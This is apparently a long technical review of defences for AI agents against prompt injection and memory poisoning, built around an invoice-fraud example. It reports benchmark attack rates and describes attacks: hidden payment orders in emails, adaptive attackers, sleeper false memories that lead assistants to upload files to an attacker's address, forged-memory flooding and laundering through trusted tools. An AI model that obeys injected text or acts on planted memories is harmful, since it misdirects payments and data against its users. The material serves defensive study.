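The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so Anthropic also tested against attackers that adapt to the model's responses. For browsers, it instead used attacks that had worked on an older model. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 with and without extra safeguards. The safeguards are probes that check tool results for apparent instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

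| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with any success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

The coding figures need two qualifications. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers usually lack. Also, when a separate classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. Without probes, all of the newer attacker's successes came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The higher figure, which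 counts both models' answers, is still the relevant one for a product that switches models this way.

Zero successes in 110 browsing scenarios is encouraging, but s could still be above zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios would be 2.7%.

A model's score also depends on which attacks the testers choose. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and this figure also counts answers from fallback models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test.

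In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which come in the user's message, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which come in outside material (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Those are failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

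In StakeBench, a set of online shopping tests from June 2026 that Rijo describes, indirect injections succeeded much more often, in 42–68% of trials against two web agents. In some cases, the attack put a competing seller at a disadvantage but the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation, and so would have had little reason to notice.

Many defences that looked strong in their first tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero. Anthropic cites this work when it warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security. These results are also the main argument for designs whose protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

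### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, here called the planner and the reader. The planner can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the reader sees untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's results in named variables, which the planner can refer to without seeing their contents. If a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague, the planner can write "send the contents of emails_0 to this colleague", and nothing in those emails can change which recipient it chooses.

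*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which a planner writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

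*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what an agent's software can do in general. A sandbox that lets an agent send email will also let a hijacked agent send private data in a plausible email. CaMeL's policy can allow legitimate emails and block the one leaking private data, because it checks where the data came from.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), makes these checks with *integrity labels*, which mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from both kinds is untrusted, so if the planner reads one untrusted email among fifty trusted records, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. A strict policy allows a payment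 only if the decision to pay and every detail of the payment are trusted.

The idea is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* described rules to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Under one rule, a program may read anything, but reading less reliable data lowers its integrity level to match, and it may not change data above its current level.

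This rule would make an email agent nearly useless if applied directly, since reading a single email would bar it from most actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names. When the planner needs information from the contents, it queries the reader and specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no or a choice from a list. The software blocks any output that doesn't match that form.

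A label can also list everyone who might have written the data, which makes it a simple record of provenance. The label protects later tasks only if it stays attached when the agent saves a note to memory.

### The invoice email in such a design

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay today's invoices. The request, the developer's policy and the company's supplier records are trusted, but the email is not. The table shows how a design based on FIDES handles the email at each step.

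| Step | What the planner receives | What the email's author can influence |
|---|---|---|
| The planner fetches new emails | A variable name, email_7 | Nothing that the planner can see |
| The reader checks whether email_7 asks for a change of bank details | "Yes" or "no" | Which of two plans the planner follows |
| The reader extracts the new account number | A variable name, account_1 | The eight digits stored in account_1 |
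| The planner proposes paying account_1 | A refusal, because the digits are untrusted | Nothing further |
| The planner holds the payment and asks an employee to call the supplier on the number already on file | The employee's answer, with a trusted label | Whether the call takes place |

The reader may still try to obey the hidden order to pay at once, but it can't pay anyone, and it can't pass the order to the planner through a yes or no or an eight-digit number. A fraudster who fully controls the reader can make it answer "no" to hide the request. The agent then pays the old account, which is the safe mistake in this example.

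Costa and colleagues rank answer types by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, which is unlikely to be enough for a useful instruction. But twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different patterns, so a developer should limit how many answers about the same email can influence an important action.

### What isolation can't check

An eight-digit account number holds about 27 bits, which is far too little for a paragraph of instructions but enough to redirect a £50,000 payment. The strict policy stops the payment only because it requires a trusted account number. An agent that pays new suppliers has no number on file for them, so the developer may let it use the one in the email. A false number then passes through a permitted field without breaking any of the design's rules.

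Integrity labels record who could have written something, not whether it is true. If an employee believes the fraudster and types the new number into the supplier records, the false number becomes trusted data. In the formula, isolation can bring s close to zero for the payment but leaves b unchanged, so the agent still needs the phone call.

The reader's own output can also do harm. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reader to write an empty summary, which the agent then sends to a colleague. The October attack on inbox summaries that Barracuda analysed would get through in the same way. CaMeL has the same limit, and Schlichtkrull notes that its developers excluded attacks that don't affect the flow of data. A developer can at least mark such a summary as untrusted when displaying it, so that the user knows outsiders may have influenced it.

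A planner can still reason badly when its data is labeled as trusted or untrusted. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large transaction and changed the password without reading the untrusted description that might have explained it. The policy allowed this because the amount carried a trusted label.

### What isolation costs

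Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks using GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 without the checks and none with them. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could still choose to open an untrusted variable and act on what it read.

The benchmark had counted three successful attacks on the full system, but the researchers reclassified them after inspecting them. Among other kinds of case, they reclassified attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. Their count of zero successful attacks therefore covers only forbidden actions, and a user who receives a corrupted text might still call the attack a success.

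The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file made the payment untrusted. The policy therefore blocked the payment, even though the Model Spec allows this kind of delegation. The policy could not be used to distinguish honest bills from fraudulent ones, so it blocked both.

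Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names or reading data it didn't need. Completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger model. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks, but they still couldn't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block.

### What a detected injection reveals about the page

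Suppose a scan finds an instruction to AI agents on one of the web pages that show the supplier's new account number. How this should change the agent's confidence in the number depends on who controls which parts of the page. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that most fraudsters simply lie without adding instructions, and that an honest page occasionally sets off the scan, for example by quoting an injection in an article about security.

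| Who controls the page | Probability before the scan | Chance that the scan finds an injection | Probability after it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest owner alone | 93% | 0.2% | 5% |
| An honest owner, but an intruder has added text | 2% | 90% | 52% |
| A fraudster | 5% | 30% | 43% |

If honest owners get the number right 95% of the time and fraudsters always show the new one, the page's likelihood ratio before the scan is between 8 and 10. After the detection, the ratio depends on what an intruder could change. If the intruder could only post a comment, the number is still the one the owner posted, and the ratio is 2.1. If the intruder could edit the whole page, the ratio is 1.05, so the page provides almost no evidence of a change.

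The instruction also helps show what its author wanted. An instruction to pay the new account makes the account number beside it very suspicious. If a comment tells agents to recommend a brand of headphones, its author probably had no interest in the supplier's bank details.

Suppose the injection is on the page that shows the old account number. A fraudster who wants the new account paid would not have shown the old one, so the page keeps its full ratio of 1/19 against a change. An agent that ignored every page with a detected injection would lose this evidence. In the invoice example, where six other pages show the new number and may share one author, the agent would then put the probability of a real change at 13% instead of 0.8%. A fraudster could cause this by posting an obvious injection as a comment on the honest page.

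An email usually has one author, so an injection in it is a stronger reason to distrust the rest of the email, unless the injection is in a quoted message from someone else. But an author who tries to manipulate an agent may still say some things that are true. The airline-ticket seller in Schlichtkrull's example, who orders agents to ignore cheaper competitors, may really be selling tickets for £100.

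Finding no instructions is much weaker evidence. With the figures above, a clean scan lowers the probability that a fraudster controls the page only from 5% to 3.6%. If fraudsters learn about the scan and leave instructions out, a clean result will be even weaker evidence.

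## Storing beliefs in memory and taking them back

An agent that saves what it reads can be misled long after the original page or email is gone. The three-month-old note about the supplier's plan to move banks may be an example. The agent needs a rule for deciding what to store, and a way to withdraw a stored belief when its source turns out to be hostile.

### When new information always wins

Agents often store memories as plain sentences, without probabilities. Logicians have studied how to change such sets of sentences since the 1980s. Their standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes to legal codes.

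In AGM, K is the set of everything the agent believes, including whatever follows logically from its other beliefs. Revising K by a new sentence a gives a new set, K \* a. The theory lists conditions that K \* a must meet. One of them, called *success*, is that K \* a always contains a. Others are that K \* a is consistent if a is, and that it keeps everything in K if a doesn't contradict K.

Suppose the agent believes that the supplier's only account is the old one, and the fraudster emails to say that it is the new one. Under the success condition, the agent must believe the email and drop the old number. If the supplier writes to correct this, the agent switches back, but it switches again if the fraudster sends another email, so it always believes whoever wrote last.

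The condition is reasonable if something outside AGM has already checked the new information, because AGM then only describes how to fit an accepted fact in with the agent's other beliefs. Makinson added the check in 1997 with *screened revision*. His abstract on PhilArchive describes first deciding whether to revise at all, then revising while protecting certain beliefs. The agent has core beliefs that no report can overturn, and it accepts a new sentence only if the sentence is consistent with them.

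For example, one of the agent's core beliefs might be that the supplier banks in the UK. It would then reject an email giving a new account abroad, but accept one giving a new account in Leeds. The old account number can't be a core belief, because the agent could then never learn of a real change.

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, generalised the check to any set C of credible sentences:

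K ∘ a = K \* a if a is in C, and K ∘ a = K otherwise

The agent could leave every change of bank details out of C, but it would then also reject a change that the supplier confirmed by phone, because C doesn't depend on who is speaking. The rule also accepts or rejects each report as a whole. If an email says that a delivery will arrive on Friday and that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent doesn't find the combination credible, it learns nothing about the delivery.

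### Believing part of a report

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, make acceptance of a claim depend on both its source and its subject. In their example, a doctor diagnoses a patient with a throat infection and also tells her that the jewel in her necklace isn't a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis but has little reason to accept the doctor's opinion of the jewel.

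Their model uses *states*, each of which settles every relevant fact. For each source, the agent sorts the states into groups. It trusts the source to identify the right group, but not to pick out the right state within it. When a report arrives, the agent

1. finds the states in which the report is true
2. adds every other state from the same groups
3. believes whatever holds in the most plausible of these states.

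Suppose the agent trusts emails about deliveries but not about bank details. There are four possible states, depending on whether the delivery comes on Friday and whether the supplier has changed banks. The two Friday states form one group and the other two form a second. The agent receives an email saying that the delivery comes on Friday and the supplier has changed banks. That matches a single state, but the agent accepts only that the true state is in the Friday group. It already thinks a change of banks is unlikely, so it concludes that the delivery comes on Friday and the supplier still uses the old account.

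The agent ignores the source if all the states are in one group, and accepts everything the source says, as in AGM, if each state has its own group. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) adds a way to adjust this trust according to the accuracy of past reports.

Booth and Hunter also show that sources can sometimes gain by passing on misleading information. Suppose an agent trusts emails about company news but not about bank details, and thinks that a supplier under new ownership would probably change banks. A fraudster can announce a takeover without mentioning bank details. In the most plausible state with a takeover, the supplier has changed banks, so the agent comes to believe that too.

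These logics also treat belief as all or nothing. They cannot express that an email raised the probability of a real change from 2% to 12%, which is enough to justify a phone call but not a payment.

### Withdrawing what a hostile source supported

In all of these theories, K contains beliefs but not the reasons for them. If the agent accepts a web page and learns a month later that a fraudster wrote it, K doesn't show which beliefs depended on that page.

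*Truth maintenance systems* keep this record. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, each belief has one or more *justifications*, which list the other beliefs it relies on. The system keeps a belief as long as at least one justification is intact. When the agent rejects a source, the system withdraws every belief that no longer has an intact justification, then checks the beliefs that relied on those, and so on. Doyle (1990) discusses truth maintenance systems alongside AGM as practical systems for belief revision.

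Suppose the agent had recorded its reasons when it wrote the note about the supplier, and now discovers that the web page behind it was fraudulent:

| Stored belief | Justification | After the agent rejects the page |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is planning to move banks | The web page | Withdrawn |
| The new account number is probably right | The planned move, together with the email | Withdrawn |
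| The supplier's office has moved to Leeds | The web page, or separately a delivery note | Kept |
| The next delivery comes on Friday | The email | Kept |

The system has to ignore circular support. If the agent writes a summary based on its note and later uses the summary to confirm the note, each would seem to justify the other even after the page is gone. A justification should count only if it leads back to a source outside the circle.

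Johan de Kleer's version, published in 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. The belief about the new account number would be labeled "the page and the email are both trustworthy". The agent can use these labels to work out what it would still believe if the email were fraudulent, before deciding whether it is. The label also shows that the belief depends on both sources, which one fraudster might control.

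An agent that stores probabilities needs the same kind of record. Suppose the sender's yes had a likelihood ratio of 6.6, as in the earlier example with 1 sender in 10 hostile. Suppose the note was independent of it and had a ratio of 3. Together they raise the probability of a real change from 2% to 29%. If the agent then rejects the page behind the note, it can divide the odds by 3 and return to 12%. An agent that had saved only the 29% couldn't do this. If the two reports weren't independent, the agent would have to recalculate from the original reports.

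Withdrawing a belief doesn't reverse what the agent did because of it. The agent may already have paid an invoice, or an employee may have copied the new number into the supplier records. If the agent also records which beliefs each action relied on, it can at least tell someone what needs correcting.

### Planting false memories

*Memory poisoning* means getting an agent to store something that will mislead it later. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on assistants that remember facts about their users. The attacker controlled one document that the user asked the assistant to read, but couldn't see or edit the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations.

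Text in the document was written to make the assistant store a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. Pulipaka and colleagues call this *sleeper* memory poisoning, because the memory has no effect until a relevant task comes up. The false memory makes an outsider's instruction look like the user's own preference, which the assistant would normally follow.

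One language model wrote the attack text and another criticised its failures, until they produced a template that worked with many documents and many false memories. The researchers tested it on 700 combinations, 500 meant to change what the assistant said and 200 meant to change what it did with its tools. The table shows how often each assistant stored the false memory, and how often it acted on one in a later, related task when the memory was in its context.

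| Model | Stored a memory about what to say | Stored a memory about what to do | Acted on a retrieved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

An attack has to succeed at three stages: storage, retrieval and use. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, a false memory about what to do came up in 94–98% of related tasks but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. Across all three stages, attacks on related tasks changed what the assistant said in 41–74% of tests and what it did in 3–66%. Attacks on unrelated tasks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

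Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories about what to do, but when it was later given such memories, it acted on 60% of them. Its protection therefore came mostly from refusing to store them. An agent that inherits notes from another program or an older model would lose much of that protection.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Both stored the false memory in 24 cases. This shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

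Telling the assistants not to form memories from outside documents helped some models more than others. With an optimised version of this instruction, Kimi K2.6 went from storing 95% of the false memories about what to say to storing 6.2%. The rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the instruction. The adapted attack also raised GPT-5.5's rate from 1.2% to 15.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of these memories under either attack. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

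### Checking memories against each other

A poisoned memory may look harmless by itself. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which sounds sensible until a phishing email arrives. Its defence retrieves several memories related to the current task and has the model reason from each one separately. It discards memories that lead to unusual reasoning, and saves that reasoning as a "lesson" that the agent checks before later actions.

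In a task using health records, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6–36%. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% refers to an earlier stage, the retrieval of poisoned records. The success rate of attacks that planted memories through ordinary-looking questions fell from about 67% to 23–26%. On a set of general-knowledge questions, success rates fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. The tests used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

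In one version of the health-records test, retrieving eight memories instead of four cut the attack's success rate from 36% to 4%. But like other majority rules, the defence depends on most of the memories being honest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other, until the honest ones look unusual.

The method also needs at least two records, because it checks whether they disagree. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version that skips the check when there is only one record. The agent with the invoice has only one note about the supplier's bank, so this defence wouldn't help it.

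Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for coordinated attacks in each entry's metadata instead of its content. Warning signs include many entries written in a short time or by the same writer. Other systems check an entry before storing it. *MemSentry* (2026) accepts it, quarantines it or sends it for review, and *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* puts disputed content in a separate "flagged bin".

### Rating the channel as well as the wording

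Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory that lists the possible values of each attribute, such as a person's employer, with a probability for each value. Every new report changes these probabilities by an amount that depends on the report's reliability rating, r.

On 385 questions about long conversations, this memory was no more accurate than one that simply kept the latest value. Ordinary conversations rarely contain the contradictory, unreliable reports that would make a difference. Singh then built 60 scenarios that did contain them, and had a language model rate how confident each statement sounded. In the four realistic types of scenario, the memory was right 100% of the time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read every statement. In a fifth type, where the true statement sounded hesitant and the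 false one confident, the memory was always wrong.

An attacker can easily sound confident. False statements written in an authoritative style received an average rating of 0.96, while hesitant ones received 0.25. Singh therefore gave each channel its own rating, according to who can write to it, and set r to the lower of the two:

r = min(channel rating, content rating)

Confident wording can then no longer raise a web page's rating above the limit for web pages. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker added false reports through a channel rated 0.2. The table shows how often the attacker changed the agent's belief, with each figure based on 400 trials.

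| Memory | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the majority value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rates wording only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the lower of the two ratings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Singh assigned the channel ratings by hand, so the simulation doesn't test whether an agent can work them out. The defence also lowered average accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a channel rated 0.3. Accuracy fell to 21% in the scenarios with the most noise, but only to 88% in those with few conflicting reports.

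### How a low rating can count against the truth

These results depend on how the formula handles low ratings. If there are n possible values, the memory treats the reported value as having a likelihood of r and divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the others. The likelihood ratio for the reported value over any other is therefore

r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

This equals 1 when r is 1/n. A rating of 1/n is therefore neutral, and a report with a lower rating makes its own content less likely. For a channel rated 0.2, the effect of a report depends on n:

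| Possible values (n) | Likelihood ratio of one report | Effect on the reported value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | Less likely |
| 5 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 2.25 | More likely |

With two possible values, the flood of false reports failed because each one made the false value less likely. An attacker who knew this could report the truth instead. Suppose four trusted reports, each rated 0.95, say that the supplier uses the old account. They raise the odds by a factor of 19⁴, or about 130,000. The fraudster then posts nine statements on a channel rated 0.2, all correctly saying the same. These divide the odds by 4⁹, or about 262,000. If the agent started at 50%, it now gives the old account a probability of 33%.

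With ten possible values, an ordinary flood of false reports works again. Each has a ratio of 2.25, so 26 of them outweigh the four trusted reports. Singh found that the defence held for channel ratings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which fits the case of two values. The memory also adds a value to its list whenever a report mentions a new one, so an attacker might be able to raise n by inventing account numbers. Singh didn't test either attack.

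Honest sources have the same problem. If a trusted employee writes "I think it's still the old account", the hesitant wording might get a rating of 0.25. With two possible values, the message would divide the odds of the old account against the new one by three. The formula may also explain part of the drop to 54%, since a rating of 0.3 is below neutral when there are two or three possible values.

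A simple repair is to raise any rating below 1/n to 1/n, so that the least trusted reports have no effect. Reports rated above 1/n still need a limit on their combined influence, such as the earlier cap of 1/q for reports that one attacker may control. The agent would still ignore true corrections from a channel rated 1/n, but those corrections would no longer make it more confident in the wrong answer.

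### Laundering

Singh's defence fails if the attacker's text passes through something the agent trusts. In one test, a trusted tool read the false reports and repeated them, so the reports took on the tool's high rating and the attack success rate returned to 100%. Singh calls this *laundering*. The remedy is *taint tracking*, which keeps a label of untrusted origin attached to information wherever it goes. When the laundered reports kept their original low rating, the success rate fell back to 0%. Singh supplied the correct labels in the simulation and did not build a system that tracks them, leaving that to future work.

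A small coding assistant showed the same pattern. A false web report that a project had moved to the database MongoDB fooled the version that kept every statement, but not the version that used Singh's channel ratings. When the report came through a trusted tool, the channel ratings failed too, and only the version with taint tracking gave the right answer.

An agent can come to trust an unreliable claim more after copying it into its own notes. For example, it might summarise a fraudster's web page, then trust the summary more than it would trust the page.

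*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory that stores integrity labels, like those in FIDES, with each entry. Each entry also has its writer's digital signature and links to the earlier entries that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. If the weight is above a threshold and the earlier entry is labeled untrusted, the new entry is labeled untrusted too. The agent can still use an untrusted entry to answer questions, but ordinary software blocks any sensitive action, such as a payment, that depends on it.

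In a scripted test, signatures alone stopped an attack that planted entries from an unregistered writer, but not two attacks in which the agent itself had signed the poisoned entry. The full system stopped all three. The script fixed how the attacker and the agent behaved, so the result confirms that the rules work as designed but is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in practice. In a small trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without the defence and in none with it. With so few runs, the true rate with the defence could still be as high as 16%.

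The untrusted label can also disappear. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways:

- The agent writes an entry without recording the link to its untrusted source, and the system treats the entry as trusted.
- Trusted sources dominate the new entry, so the link to the untrusted one has a low weight. With a threshold of 0.3, a link of 0.2 loses the label.
- The agent summarises its own summaries. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, the fifth has a weight of about 0.22 and the label is lost there.

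Giving every link a weight of 1 prevents the last two, but marks more harmless entries as untrusted. A stricter setting handles missing links by blocking sensitive actions that rely on any entry without a recorded source. This would stop the agent from paying an invoice on the basis of its old note, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that a user had saved directly. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which checks memories as agents write, retrieve and share them, also depends on reliable records of origin, so forged ones may get past it.

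Taint tracking and truth maintenance can give different results for the same belief. Suppose a fraudster's page and a delivery note both say that the supplier's office is in Leeds. Under MemLineage's rule, a belief drawn from both is untrusted, because one untrusted source is enough to make it so. A truth maintenance system keeps the belief after rejecting the page, because the delivery note still supports it. To use the belief for a sensitive action, the agent can derive it again from the delivery note alone.

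Ouyang and Hou do something similar for payments. If the attacker's text supplied the recipient but a trusted bill names the right one, their software substitutes the name from the bill. In six banking tests, the agent completed five tasks this way, compared with four when the software refused the payment.

Their system also keeps every entry, even deleted ones, which it labels with a signed marker giving the reason for deletion. An attacker therefore can't quietly remove evidence, and an agent that rejected an honest source by mistake can restore what it withdrew.

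## When to discount, quarantine or ignore a source

If reading a report takes no resources and an agent will use the report correctly, the agent never expects to do worse by reading it. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier (London and Mohseni, 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). The proof depends on several conditions, and an attacker can break most of them. Whether the agent should discount, quarantine or ignore a source depends largely on which condition has failed.

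### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent must choose one act, a, from several, and can first read a report whose possible contents are e₁, e₂ and so on. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has read e, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent that chooses without reading has to use the same act whatever the report would have said, so the best it can expect is

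maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e)

An agent that reads first can pick the best act for each report, and expects

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e)

For each possible report, the best act given that report is at least as good as the act that would be best without reading. Expected value is a probability-weighted sum over the possible reports, so reading first has at least as high an expected value as not reading. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately does at least as well as imposing one regime on all of them.

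In the invoice example, suppose that paying the old account after a real change costs £500 in delays, and paying the new account when nothing has changed loses £50,000. A £20 phone call always establishes whether the change is real. The agent can also ask the email's sender for free. If the sender says yes, the probability of a real change rises from 2% to 12%, assuming as before that 1 sender in 10 is hostile. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such invoices.

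| Policy | Calls | Late payments | Payments to the wrong account | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask, pay the old account | 0 | 20 | 0 | £10,000 |
| Don't ask, call about every invoice | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | £20,000 |
| Ask, and call after each yes | 161 | 1 | 0 | £3,700 |
| Ask, and pay the new account after each yes | 0 | 1 | 142 | £7.1 million |

Asking saves about £6 per invoice, even though the agent never comes close to believing the sender. The last row shows the result for an agent that reads the same answers but uses them badly.

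A report has no value if it can't change what the agent does. If a late payment cost only £100, a 12% chance of one would have an expected cost of £12, which is less than the cost of the call, and the agent would pay the old account whichever answer it got. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the same result for finding out whether a tool has degraded. The value of finding out is never negative, and it is zero when the same action is best either way.

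### Discount when the model of the source is sound

The theorem supports reading a source and discounting its claims when the agent understands how both honest and hostile senders behave and the text can affect the agent only by changing its beliefs. In that case, ignoring the source would waste useful evidence.

The agent's model of the source doesn't have to be exact. When the agent knew only that between 5% and 30% of senders were hostile, the probability of a real change after a yes was between 6% and 17%. With the costs above, a call is worth making whenever that probability is over 4% (£20 out of £500), so the agent should call even at the low end of the range.

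An agent whose model is badly wrong may do better to ignore a source. Ahmed and Salow point out that the theorem guarantees a better result only "in expectation", judged by the agent's own beliefs before it reads. They also cite earlier work showing that the theorem can fail for agents that take signals at face value. For example, an agent that wrongly treats ten matching web pages as independent will pay the new account without calling. If the correct probability of a real change is only 12%, because one fraudster may control all ten pages, the payment loses about £44,000 on average. Ignoring the pages and paying the old account would have cost about £58.

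### Quarantine when text can act other than through belief

Good's proof assumes that the agent will choose the best act after reading. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz makes explicit that the agent's future self is assumed to update correctly and maximise expected utility. A prompt injection breaks this assumption, because the agent may follow the injected instructions regardless of what it believes.

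Reading the sender's answers saves about £6 per invoice, while a successful injection costs £50,000. The gain disappears if about 1 email in 7,900 contains a successful injection. At the 0.1% success rate per attempt that Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5.1, one email in eight would have to contain an attack to reach that point, or one in eighty at a 1% success rate.

Quarantine can keep the gain and remove most of the risk, because the agent needs only a yes or a no from the email. Ahmed and Salow, writing about bets, not software agents, defend a principle that fits this design. They call it Conditionality, according to which a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, someone could program a computer to place a bet that depends on what a coin is made of, without ever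 finding out the material. Similarly, software can hold a payment whenever an isolated reader answers yes, while the model that plans payments never sees the email.

Ahmed and Salow's argument for preferring this principle to Good's theorem uses an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions. An observer can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The observer loses in the same way at every other position. Ahmed and Salow accept that this depends on the disputed view that people can't always tell exactly what their perceptual evidence is. A machine that read the hand exactly and placed the bet would avoid the problem.

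An isolated reader can still report a lie accurately, so the agent should also discount its answer.

### Ignore when reading does more harm than good

An agent may understand a source so poorly that it can't tell whether a yes supports a claim or counts against it. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities. Suppose a claim is exactly 50% likely, and a £40 purchase pays £100 if the claim is true, so buying is worth £10 on average. If a source of unknown honesty then widens the 50% to a range from 0% to 100%, an effect called dilation, an agent that plans for the worst case refuses the purchase and loses the £10 average gain it would have had by ignoring the source.

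Reading a source may also cost too much. In the invoice example, the agent should spend no more than about £6 on getting and processing the sender's answer. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes agents that use up resources on each piece of evidence they process, and therefore stop once they have enough to support one conclusion or the other. This is sensible when nobody controls the order of the evidence. An attacker who gets hostile pages to the top of the search results could make such an agent stop before it reaches a page from an honest source.

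The hardest case is an attacker who profits from the way the agent responds. Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, shows that free information can't hurt someone whose outcome doesn't depend on other people's choices, but can hurt someone whose outcome does. In one example, a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely and currently puts it at 80%, so the prosecutor is going to win. An investigator then publishes free findings that, in about 40% of cases, push the probability just below 50%. In those cases, the prosecutor has to buy more evidence from the investigator to have a chance of winning.

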